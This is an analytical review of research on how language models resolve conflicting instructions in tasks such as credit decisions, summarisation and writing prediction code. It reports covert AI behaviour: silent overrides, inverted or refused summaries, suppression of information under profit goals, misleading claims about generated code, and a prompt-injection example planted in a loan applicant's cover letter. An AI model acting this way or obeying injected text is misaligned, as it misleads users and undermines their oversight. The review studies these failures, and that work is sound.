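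In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respect that order. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory requirements that a program can check, such as English versus French or at least 300 words versus fewer than 50. They put one requirement in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task, then swapped them, which made 1,200 prompts in total. The table shows how often six models met the requirement when it stood alone, when the user contradicted it, and when the system message added that the model must always follow it.

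| Model | Alone | Contradicted | Contradicted, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

The models could meet the requirements, so lack of ability explains little of the drop. All six also tended to use lower case rather than capitals, write more sentences rather than fewer, and leave keywords out rather than include them, whichever instruction had priority.

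In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues put both requirements in the user's message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern. Their measure was the priority adherence ratio,

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

where $R_1$ is the share of responses that meet only the requirement with priority and $R_2$ the share that meet only the other one. GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 47.5 percent with system and user roles, 70.0 percent with the chief executive and intern, and 77.8 percent when most experts supposedly backed one requirement. The paper concludes that social hierarchies learned in pretraining influence models more than the roles added in post-training.

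That conclusion is only partly convincing. The second experiment balanced the order of the two requirements, so a model that ignored status should score about 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.4 percent with the chief executive and intern. This is higher than its 23.6 percent with system and user roles, but it is still below 50 percent and so is little evidence that the model deferred to the chief executive. In the first experiment, the user's requirement always came later and was next to the task, which probably gave it an advantage. Expert consensus is the only kind of status that clearly worked for all three models tested, with ratios between 62 and 78 percent.

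*Who is In Charge?* reports an attempt to restore the system message's priority by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. This strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to favour, and random vectors did the same. Making a model more obedient in general is evidently not enough when two instructions conflict.

Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 model configurations and found that they followed the system message over a conflicting user message 84.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 96.6 percent when there was no conflict. Geng and colleagues used different prompts, so comparing the two sets of figures gives only a rough measure of progress, but the gap is too wide for the prompts alone to explain.

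Models did worse when the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output, such as the results of a document search. They then followed the user's instruction 69.6 percent of the time, averaging 79.3 percent for closed models and 55.5 percent for open ones. For example, if a lender's system retrieves applicants' documents, an applicant could add a line to a cover letter telling the model to approve the loan.

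### Contradictions that models notice but do not mention

One author can also write two instructions that cannot both be followed. When a long policy is amended, a new paragraph that welcomes recent graduates may contradict an old one that requires two years with the same employer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such contradictions in *ConInstruct*, using 100 writing requests of about 139 words each. They added one or more requirements that contradicted something already in the request, such as "at least 10 sentences" after "exactly five sentences".

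Strong models could usually detect a conflict in a request when asked directly. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 of 91.5 percent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 and GPT-4o 84.9, compared with about 49 for random guessing. But when told to carry out a request with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, the best detector, did so 96 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts most often of the six models tested, but still in only 45 percent of cases. The share of requests it answered without mentioning the conflicts fell from 53 percent with one or two conflicts to 16 percent with five or six.

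One prompt told models to look for conflicts and ask about them. With it, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96 percent of the requests with a conflict, but also in 40 percent of those without one. This might still be a good trade for a lender if a person checks the policy once before use, since a false alarm then takes a few minutes to handle, but the false alarms would be a nuisance if the check ran on every application.

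The models were more likely to meet a requirement when it came after the one that contradicted it. GPT-4o met an original requirement 87 percent of the time when nothing contradicted it, 65 percent when the contradiction came before it, and 44 percent when the contradiction came after it. The other six models in this comparison also did worse when the contradiction came last, though for Claude 3.5 Haiku the difference was only a percentage point. GPT-4o followed the newer requirement only about half the time even when it came last, so a lender who appends an amendment to a policy can't assume that the model will follow it.

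### Too many rules at once

Instructions can also compete without contradicting each other. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as words to include or avoid. With 80 rules, no model produced an answer that satisfied them all. Changing the format of the list did not help, and moving it between the system message and the user's message helped some models but hurt others.

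As with CL-bench, the all-or-nothing scoring makes this result look worse than it is. At 93 percent per rule, a perfect answer to 80 independent rules would occur about once in 330 attempts, and Eliav collected 160 answers per model at that length. A model could therefore give no perfect answers and still follow each rule well. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also found, with fewer instructions, that success on individual instructions held up much better than success on all of them together.

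However, compliance with each rule does eventually fall as rules are added. Kutomanov isolated the effect by having GPT-4o mini replace words in meaningless text, with one rule per word. The model made at least 95 percent of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, but only with up to 18 or 19 when the whole text needed replacing. Kutomanov also describes IFScale, a 2025 test in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. With all 500, the best model included 68 percent. Some reasoning models were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, whereas others declined steadily from the start. Most errors were omissions, and with 150 to 200 instructions, models made the most errors on those later in the list.

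Models struggle with far fewer requirements when the instructions are realistic. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025) come from real applications and average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. The best model followed fewer than 30 percent of these instructions completely, which is roughly the result expected if it met each requirement 90 percent of the time. Some requirements may also be hard to satisfy together without strictly contradicting each other, which *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) calls "soft conflicts".

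Additional demands can also make the prediction itself less accurate. In one experiment that Kutomanov reviews, adding requirements about the form of the answer to arithmetic problems lowered one model's accuracy from 93 to 27 percent. A lender who adds rules about tone and layout to a credit policy could therefore get worse decisions, even if the output is better formatted.

A credit policy is easier to follow than these tests in one respect, because most of its rules do not apply to a given applicant. But compliance is harder to check. A reader can see that a keyword is missing from a report, but the word "approve" looks the same whether the model applied all 36 rules or skipped the one that mattered. Using a second model as the checker is also risky. Kutomanov's review reports that, with ten instructions, a judge model passed 65.7 percent of answers as fully compliant, while a program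 passed only 21.3 percent. *AGENTIF* recommends dividing long instructions into several shorter tasks. Voboril's loan-checking prototype already did this, so a skipped rule would at least show up as a missing verdict.

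## Changes the model makes without saying so

A lender might instruct a model to count a gap in employment against an applicant even if the applicant was on parental leave. A model whose post-training discourages such a rule could refuse to decide the case, or apply the rule but add that it may be discriminatory. In a silent override, it would instead leave the rule out and return "approve" as though it had applied the whole policy.

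A lender will notice a refusal or an objection, but a silent override looks like a compliant decision. To find it, the lender has to work out independently what the policy requires for that applicant, which is the work it wanted the model to do. Spot checks are also inefficient. If a model overrides the policy in 10 of 1,000 decisions, a random sample of 50 has about a 40 percent chance of including any of the 10. Even if the sample includes one, the reviewer may miss it, because approving someone who took parental leave seems sensible.

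*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) sorts models' responses to an instruction to give purely strategic advice and leave values out. Some responses openly override the instruction and withhold the advice. Others give the advice but call the instruction inappropriate. A third group appears to comply but brings in values under strategic language, such as "your reputation depends on trust". A cynical adviser might say the same thing, since reputation does matter to strategy, so a single response can't show whether the model was evading the instruction or giving good strategic advice.

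*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions. Its tests include GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem is not limited to old or small models.

### Summaries of claims that contradict training

The most detailed evidence comes from Zahraei and colleagues, who in 2026 told models to summarise a document in one sentence. This task is simpler than applying a credit policy, and the document determines what a faithful answer is. A bank might similarly use a model to condense an applicant's letter for a loan officer.

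The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, with an average length of 264 words. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The claim agrees with what models learned in training in the confirming version and conflicts with it in the opposing version. Since nothing else differs, any consistent difference in how faithfully a model summarises the two must come from the claim.

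Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, compared each summary with its document and sorted the summaries into eight categories. The first two categories in the table count as faithful. The last column is a rough guide to what someone who reads only the summary could notice.

| What the summary does | Faithful? | Would a reader notice the model's disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the claim as written | Yes | There is nothing to notice |
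| Reports the claim and adds a separate disclaimer | Yes | Yes |
| Weakens the claim, for example from "confirmed" to "alleges" | No | Probably not |
| Inserts a verdict such as "falsely" | No | Usually |
| Reports the claim, then corrects it | No | Usually |
| Treats the document as satire or fiction | No | Sometimes |
| Refuses to summarise | No | Yes |
| States the opposite of the claim | No | No |

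The main measure is the difference between the two rates of faithful summaries:

$$\text{FaithGap} = P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{confirming}) - P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{opposing})$$

A gap of zero means a model reports both kinds of claim equally well. Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from eight families, and all had a positive gap. A small Tulu-3 model that had received supervised tuning without safety examples had the smallest gap, 3.8 percentage points. It summarised only the confirming version faithfully in 70 pairs and only the opposing version faithfully in 35. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points. Within families, the gap varied with model size. It was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version.

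The documents covered health misinformation, social bias, false facts and wrong mathematics, and also political, moral and scientific questions that have no settled answer. The gap was close to zero on the unsettled questions, which is good evidence that a model changes a claim because it conflicts with a confident prior expectation.

However, much of the gap comes from refusals, which the user can see. On safety-related documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6 percent of the opposing versions and stated the opposite in only 1.3 percent. Tulu-3 70B had a similar overall gap after preference training, but it stated the opposite in 46.9 percent, so someone relying on it would often have believed that a study found the reverse of what it reported. Zahraei and colleagues publish the full breakdown because these failures affect readers differently, though their title describes the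 whole problem as silent.

### How the gap grows during training

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 released checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, so Zahraei and colleagues could measure when the gap appeared.

| Model | Gap after supervised tuning | Gap after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

These models learned preferences through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^{+}$ and a rejected response $y^{-}$. Training minimises

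$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_0$ those of the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula contains no reason for the preference. If someone rejected a summary because it repeated a dangerous health claim, the model could learn to avoid such claims even when the task is to report them.

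Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference data penalise repeating a harmful claim heavily and an inaccurate summary only lightly, and that the model then generalises from this to topics unrelated to safety.

Preference training also changed the kind of failure. On safety-related documents, Tulu-3 70B's share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9 percent after supervised tuning to 36.3 percent after preference training, while the share stating the opposite rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent. Hedging rose slightly, from 2.3 to 4.9 percent, so the figures for this model don't support the paper's claim that preference training removed the hedges that would have made the changes visible. Hedges were already rare after supervised tuning, and they increased much less than the inversions did.

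### How good is the evidence for the proposed cause?

The researchers tested whether safety data are responsible by training their own models from Llama 3.1 8B using the Tulu-3 recipe, with and without the safety examples. After preference training, removing these examples improved the faithfulness of summaries of safety-related documents by 7.5 points. But it slightly worsened summaries of false facts and wrong mathematics, and the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Safety data therefore explain part of the problem on safety topics and very little of it on other topics.

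Preference training also accounted for less of the gap in this experiment than in the released models. Supervised tuning alone produced a gap of 9.7 points, and preference training added 12.1. In the released Tulu-3 70B, preference training accounted for 27 of 31.2 points. It was the largest single step in both cases, but its contribution evidently depends on the model and the data.

The researchers also scored summaries with Tulu-3's reward model. The faithful summary scored higher in 97.4 percent of pairs on unsettled questions and in 78.6 percent on safety topics. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the training signal generally rewards overrides. However, the faithful summary won least often on the topics where models are least faithful. The evidence is fairly weak, because another way of pairing the summaries gave a conflicting result.

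In a more direct experiment, the researchers changed the preference data so that faithful summaries of opposing documents were the preferred responses, then repeated the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which shows that preference data can strongly affect it. This does not prove that the original preferences caused the gap, since directly rewarding faithful summaries might reduce it whatever its cause.

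These experiments also cannot separate the effect of DPO from the effect of its training data. Another method trained on the same preferences might do just as much damage. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating the two effects would require training matched models on identical data with several methods.

There is stronger evidence that post-training as a whole is responsible. The researchers compared the probabilities that OLMo-3 7B assigned to a fixed set of summaries at different stages. For safety topics, the model favored faithful summaries more strongly before post-training than after, with a marked dip at the preference stage. A final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, did little to help, lowering the gap for Tulu-3 8B from 26.1 to 23.2 points and leaving the 70B version at 31.4. Rewarding a model for solving an equation correctly does not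 reward it for accurately reporting someone else's wrong equation.

### Reasoning and prompts that ask for faithfulness

Reasoning helped models give deliberately wrong answers and resist a pattern of earlier replies, but it often hurt in the summary test. Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points when it wrote out its reasoning first. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model carry out an awkward request but can also lead it to justify not doing so.

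The gap alone can mislead, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its share of faithful summaries fell from 66.7 to 10.3 percent for opposing documents, but the gap stayed at about 32 points because the share for confirming documents also fell sharply, to 42.4 percent. Claude often treated the documents as parodies or thought experiments, even when their claims were correct. Its suspicion was partly justified because the researchers had invented the studies, but they had not asked it to judge whether the documents were authentic.

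The written reasoning did not always reveal an override. In 65.1 percent of cases, Claude's reasoning described the document as misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy. In GPT-4o's most common failure, the reasoning discussed the document's structure or style but never whether the claim was true, and the model changed the claim anyway. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned neutrally and reported the claim in 81.3 percent of cases. Zahraei and colleagues consider Claude's pattern the most dangerous in practice because it looks responsible. GPT-4o's pattern seems worse for a user who can read the reasoning, because Claude's reasoning at least shows that the model treats the source as untrustworthy.

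The researchers added an instruction to report only what the document states, without adding any knowledge, opinion or judgement. Across 15 models, the median improvement in faithfulness was 8.8 points. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each gained about 17 points, but five models became less faithful.

Instructing a model not to add disclaimers can backfire. On safety and social topics, Gemma-3 12B had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. When a new instruction prohibited disclaimers, its faithfulness on these topics fell by 26.3 points. Similarly, if a lender requires a one-word answer, "approve" or "deny", the model cannot apply the lender's rule and also object to it.

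### How far the summary results extend

To test whether the effect depends on asking for a summary, the researchers gave the models the same documents with different tasks. In one, which is close to classification, the model had to label the document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither, based only on the text. The claim was the document's own conclusion, so the right label was always "support". Across 19 open checkpoints, the average gap was 33.0 points on safety topics, 13.2 on facts and mathematics, and 0.8 on unsettled questions. Forcing the model to choose a label therefore does not prevent overrides, and it leaves less room for a hint that something is wrong.

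But these were still the same 940 pairs. It is unclear how much they show about a lender's policy, which may be unusual but is rarely false or dangerous.

Failures were milder with real documents. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 posts containing health misinformation. When simply asked for a summary, the models were unfaithful in 37.2 to 45.7 percent of cases, but only two of all 4,592 responses stated the opposite of a post. Most failures weakened the claim instead. Some of these may not be real failures, since it is normal to write that a stranger's post "claims" something. The high rates of inversion may occur only with false claims presented with the authority of a large study.

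With written reasoning, the unfaithful share on these posts ranged from 16.8 to 41.8 percent, lower than without it. So the finding that reasoning makes models less faithful may also depend on the type of document.

Using a model as judge is a smaller concern, because its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.952 for faithful versus unfaithful and 0.869 for all eight categories). The judge was not told which version of a document it was reading, though it could often have inferred this from the claim. It also went through post-training and might share some of the tendencies it was judging, but its agreement with people makes a large bias unlikely.

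### Business goals in the system prompt

A model can also make silent changes by doing more than an instruction asks. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) studies system prompts with ordinary corporate goals, such as prioritising shareholder value. The prompts never told models to ignore safety concerns, but the models began to suppress inconvenient information. The effect was still 5.4 percentage points when the prompt listed concrete costs on both sides. A lender who opens a credit policy with a sentence about profitability might therefore hear less about doubtful applications without asking for that.

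Here a model appears to infer what its employer would like and act on that. A more obedient model might do this even more. This differs from the problem in the summary test, where the model's training displaced the instruction.

### When should a model depart from an instruction?

Few people think a model should follow every instruction. Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to requests to report what a source contains. If someone asks whether to drink bleach, a model should intervene regardless of what a document says. People disagree about how far a model may depart from instructions in less extreme cases, and whether it must tell the user when it does.

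One argument for deference is that a developer should not impose its values on everyone who uses its models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and which instructions take precedence. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It argues that the models should instead follow the Spec and the applicable instructions, even where some people would disagree with the result.

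Deference also matters for oversight. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) points out that ordinary users can't change the system prompt, so they have to control a model through instructions. A model that directs other models is in the same position. Neither has much control if instructions don't reliably change what the model does. A lender has a more practical reason to want deference, because it may know things the model doesn't, such as why its clients can afford an unusually high debt ratio.

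One argument for letting models use judgement is that no instruction covers every situation. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argued that models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. The new Spec, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns that a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed". Some instructions are also wrong or illegal. The models that gave foreign-worker status less weight than a bank's old decisions did may have decided more fairly by not following the instruction.

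Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, gives judgement a larger role. Mowshowitz describes it as emphasising character and virtue, while the Model Spec emphasises principles and rules of action, and thinks the October update may have widened the difference. Rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict, but good character should help more in cases the rules do not cover. When a developer relies more on a model's judgement, users have a greater need to know when the model has followed that judgement instead of their instruction.

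Both arguments are compatible with a middle position, in which a model may depart from an instruction if it tells the user. The lender then keeps the final decision, and the model can still resist an illegal rule. The strongest argument for deference is that the user loses control when a model departs from instructions, but this applies mainly to departures the user doesn't know about.

The October Spec comes close to this position. It criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and warns of "paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they will eventually make. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model does as well as what it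 knows. That suggests the model should either apply the parental-leave rule and state its objection or openly decline to apply it.

The Spec does not require a model to announce every adjustment. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should use what it knows about a user silently or naturally where possible, but must not override the details of a request. That distinction is reasonable but can be hard to apply. A model that denies a borderline applicant because it knows the loan officer usually prefers cautious decisions may have filled a gap in the policy or changed it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

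Publishing a standard does not guarantee that models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec. It describes the Spec as a "north star" and says OpenAI keeps working to bring its systems closer to it.

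Visible departures also cause problems. If a model objects to the same lawful rule in every application, loan officers will soon stop reading its objections. Software that extracts only "approve" or "deny" may discard the objections before anyone sees them. The lender can avoid the second problem by giving the model a separate field for objections and a third verdict for cases where it will not apply the policy.

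Departures that a model cannot report are a harder problem. GPT-4o's reasoning often contained no sign that it was about to change a claim, so an extra field for disclosing changes would probably have stayed empty in those cases. If the lender suspects that a model ignores the parental-leave rule, it can submit the same application with and without the rule and compare the decisions.

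## When the model writes the prediction procedure

A lender can also have a language model build a prediction system instead of having it judge each applicant. The lender describes its data and the purpose of the predictions, and the language model writes a program that fits a statistical model to past cases and scores new ones. Anthropic finds that when people use its coding agent, Claude Code, they choose what to build and the agent chooses how to build it. For a prediction program, the agent's choices include which past cases to learn from, and that can change what the scores mean.

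Mistakes also spread differently. A model that labels applications one at a time and breaks a rule in 5 percent of them still gets the rest right. If it writes the same mistake into a program, the mistake affects every later applicant the rule covers until someone corrects the code. But one correction fixes the mistake for all of them, and a program gives identical applications identical scores, which is part of the appeal of turning written rules into code.

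In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic write programs that predict the quantity a decision-maker needs.

### Past decisions that changed the outcomes

Staff at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to screen a child in, which means opening an investigation and offering the family services, or to screen the child out. They want to know how likely the child is to be harmed if they do nothing. Harm is hard to observe, so Zhang and Coston use re-referral as a proxy, meaning another report to the hotline about the same child within six months.

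This question cannot be answered directly from the agency's records, because services helped some of the children in them. Zhang and Coston call this problem decision dependency, meaning that past decisions affected the outcomes in the data. A lender has the same problem if it gave payment holidays to its most troubled borrowers, since some of them then repaid loans they would otherwise have defaulted on.

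A hypothetical agency with 200 records shows how much this can matter. Half of the children have several earlier referrals and half have few.

| | Several earlier referrals | Few earlier referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 80 children, 16 re-referred (20%) | 20 children, 4 re-referred (20%) |
| Screened out | 20 children, 10 re-referred (50%) | 80 children, 24 re-referred (30%) |
| All records | 26% | 28% |

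Suppose the screened-out children in each column are typical of that column. Without services, the children with several earlier referrals would then have a 50 percent risk and the others 30 percent. But a program trained on all the records would rate the first group as slightly safer, at 26 percent versus 28, because the agency had helped most of them. If the agency used those scores to choose whom to investigate, it would turn away the children who benefit most from its help. The program would still look accurate on past records because its scores would match the recorded rates.

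The average effect in real data can be smaller. In the hotline records that inspired Zhang and Coston's test, the recorded re-referral rate was 25 percent. They estimate that it would have been 30 percent if the agency had screened every child out and 20 percent if it had screened every child in.

### The target and how to estimate it

Let $X$ be what the agency knows about a child at the time of the call. Let $T$ be 1 if the agency screens the child in and 0 if it screens the child out, and let $Y$ be the recorded outcome. $Y(0)$ is the outcome the child would have if screened out, and $Y(1)$ is the outcome if screened in. Nobody can observe $Y(0)$ for a child the agency screened in.

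A program trained on all the records estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the average recorded outcome for children with features $X$. The agency needs $\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X]$, the average outcome if it screened all of those children out. If $p_0(X)$ is the probability that the agency screens out a child with features $X$, and the assumptions below hold, the difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \big(1 - p_0(X)\big)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid X]\big)$$

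The error is therefore largest for the children whom the agency usually helps and who benefit most from its help. In the example, it is 0.8 × (0.50 − 0.20), or 24 percentage points, for the first group and 2 points for the second.

Estimating the target from the records requires four assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a screened-out child is $Y(0)$. No interference means that decisions about one child do not affect another child's outcome. Conditional ignorability means that, among children with the same $X$, the screening decision is unrelated to what would have happened to them. Overlap means that $p_0(X)$ is above zero wherever the agency needs a prediction, so there are screened-out children to learn from.

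One valid procedure is to train only on the untreated cases, here the children whom the agency screened out:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, T = 0] = \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X, T = 0] = \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X]$$

The first step follows from consistency and the second from conditional ignorability. The other procedure reweights the untreated cases so that they stand in for everyone:

$$w = \frac{\mathbf{1}[T = 0]}{p_0(X)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[wY \mid X]$$

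In the example, the agency screened out one in five children with several earlier referrals, so each of those 20 children gets a weight of 5. Their 10 re-referrals then count as 50 among 100 children, which gives the right risk of 50 percent. The screened-in children get a weight of zero.

Zhang and Coston also accept a variant of the first procedure in which the program trains on everyone, with the screening decision as an input, and then predicts as if the agency had screened out each new child. They reject a weighting scheme that looks similar but keeps the outcomes of both groups, because it leaves the effect of services in the training data.

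Correct code does not make the assumptions true. Suppose hotline workers often screened a child out because a reliable grandmother had moved in, and nobody recorded this. The screened-out children would then be safer than their records suggest, and both procedures would underestimate the risk for the rest.

### Seven versions of one request

Every request described a setting, explained the columns of a dataset, showed ten rows and asked for Python code. In the healthcare version, the target was a patient's cost without enrolment in a programme that gives extra support to patients with complex needs. In the employment version, the target was a person's earnings without job training.

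Zhang and Coston then tested seven levels of guidance. The lightest version gave none. Three versions described the situation in ordinary language and left the target implicit, stated it briefly or stated it in full. A fifth gave the target in formal notation, along with the assumption of conditional ignorability. A sixth told the model to train only on untreated cases and explained why. The last combined the formal target, the assumption and the procedure.

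They sent each version to each model 30 times and collected 9,240 responses in total, including those for a second child-welfare dataset that they report separately. The six older models, tested in August 2026, ranged from GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The five newer models, tested in September, were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. The table shows the percentage of responses with a valid procedure, with the older models first.

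| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 23 | 0 / 2 | 20 / 78 |
| Situation, target implicit | 51 / 100 | 57 / 99 | 51 / 99 |
| Situation, target stated briefly | 56 / 99 | 67 / 99 | 79 / 100 |
| Situation, target stated in full | 68 / 100 | 72 / 99 | 78 / 100 |
| Formal target and assumption | 93 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| Procedure | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
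| Target, assumption and procedure | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored the code and was also one of the models tested. This probably did not distort the table, because it agreed with a human author on whether the procedure was valid in 104 of 105 responses from newer models. Nobody ran the programs, so the percentages do not measure how many would work or how accurate their predictions would be.

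### Unstated requirements and ignored ones

The results without guidance are not failures to follow an instruction. The child-welfare prompt asked for "a predictive model for re_referred" (the column that records re-referrals) that would inform future screening decisions. A program trained on all the records does predict that column, but it misses a requirement implied by the purpose that the user never wrote down. A good statistician would have noticed the requirement or asked, so the omission is still a serious weakness in a model that people use in place of a statistician.

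When the prompt doesn't specify a method, the model has to rely on its training to choose one, and the results differ greatly between settings. Zhang and Coston suspect that the newer models did best on employment because that dataset is famous in research on the effects of programmes, where decision dependency is a standard concern. They had renamed the columns and altered the numbers. Only 1.6 percent of the newer models' employment responses named a source, but a model can recognise a dataset without naming it.

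In healthcare, 26.3 percent of the newer models' responses named the source or related research, yet hardly any addressed decision dependency without guidance. The original healthcare study is known for a different problem, that cost is a poor measure of medical need and made Black patients seem healthier than they were. Knowing the study may have alerted the models to that problem instead. Another possible explanation is that only about 0.9 percent of the patients were enrolled, so ten typical rows would probably include none of them, and the programme can have had little effect on average costs. Its effect could still matter for the sickest patients, if they are the ones who usually get the extra support.

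Newer models also varied widely. Without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 used a valid procedure in 24 of 30 child-welfare responses, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. In employment, GPT-6 Astra used one in 3 of 30 responses, and the other four models each did so in 26 to 30.

Once the prompt stated the target in full, a model whose program estimated something else was not following the instruction. The six older models wrote such programs in 147 of 540 responses, all from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer models did so in one response in 450.

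But when the prompt gave the procedure, Haiku and GPT-5 nano used it in all 180 of their responses. They could follow a direction about which records to use, but evidently had trouble working out which records the stated target required. Seen alone, their 147 failures could be mistaken for a disregard of instructions.

With the target, assumption and procedure all stated, 985 of 987 responses used a valid procedure. This is good evidence that models can follow complete instructions very reliably. It is stronger evidence than an ordinary accuracy score because the instruction clearly caused the result, since without guidance the older models trained on the wrong records in every child-welfare response. The total excludes three requests in which GPT-5.6 Sol openly declined to score individual children, as it also did in ten of the 30 requests without guidance.

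However, the direction was easy to follow. Keeping only the untreated cases takes one line of code, the prompt gave a sensible reason for doing so, and the direction did not conflict with good statistical practice. The result therefore does not show that a model would be as reliable when told to implement an odd weighting or a definition it considers wrong.

Zhang and Coston conclude that describing the practical situation appears to be enough for the newer models, which succeeded in 1,345 of 1,350 responses to the three ordinary-language versions. But those descriptions included quite a lot of help. They covered the possibility that screening might have protective effects, permission to use the screening decision in training, and the fact that it would not be available at prediction time. A user who knows to include all of this has already noticed most of the problem.

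### When the explanation and the code disagree

Each response contained both prose and code, and the models often identified a problem in the prose but left it in the code. Without guidance, the newer models acknowledged but did not address decision dependency in 57 percent of child-welfare responses, 40 percent of healthcare responses and 14 percent of employment responses. GPT-6 Astra acknowledged the problem in 28 of 30 child-welfare responses and fixed it in none.

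Some of these responses included a clear warning about the mismatch. One employment response described its model this way: "It does not estimate earnings without training". The scoring model found such explicit warnings in 63 of the 86 mismatched child-welfare responses, 25 of the 60 in healthcare and all 21 in employment. A user who asked for a prediction of a particular column, and got it with a clear warning about its limits, has not been misled. But the user may still miss the warning, and the program will produce the same scores whether or not the user sees it.

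The remaining 58 responses discussed the problem without clearly telling the user that the program did not solve it. A reader could easily take such a discussion to mean that the code handles the problem. These counts are less certain than the ones for code, because the scoring model and the human author agreed less often on what counts as an acknowledgement (95 of 105 responses).

A few responses included misleading claims about what their programs predicted. In one, the prompt defined high risk as risk if the agency screened the child out. The program trained on all the children, but the response claimed that users could rank cases by exactly that risk. The older models made misleading claims in 8.1 percent of responses to the ordinary-language prompts, compared with 3.8 percent without guidance. The corresponding rates for the newer models were 0.15 and 1.1 percent. More information may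 have led the older models to repeat the target in their explanations even when they could not turn it into code.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results show why a confident explanation is poor evidence that a program follows its instructions. When the child-welfare prompt gave the target in formal notation, 12 of the model's 30 programs estimated something else, and the scoring model counted 12 misleading claims. For the user, the effect is the same as a silent override. The model probably misunderstood the target rather than resisted it, since nothing about the target conflicts with the values it was trained to have.

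Models can also write valid code without stating the assumptions behind it. When the prompt gave only the procedure, the older models named at least one assumption the procedure depends on in 2.4 percent of their valid responses, and the newer models did so in 21.1 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 named one in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses but in only 3 of 30 healthcare responses. An agency could therefore receive the program it requested without learning that unrecorded reasons for screening could invalidate it.

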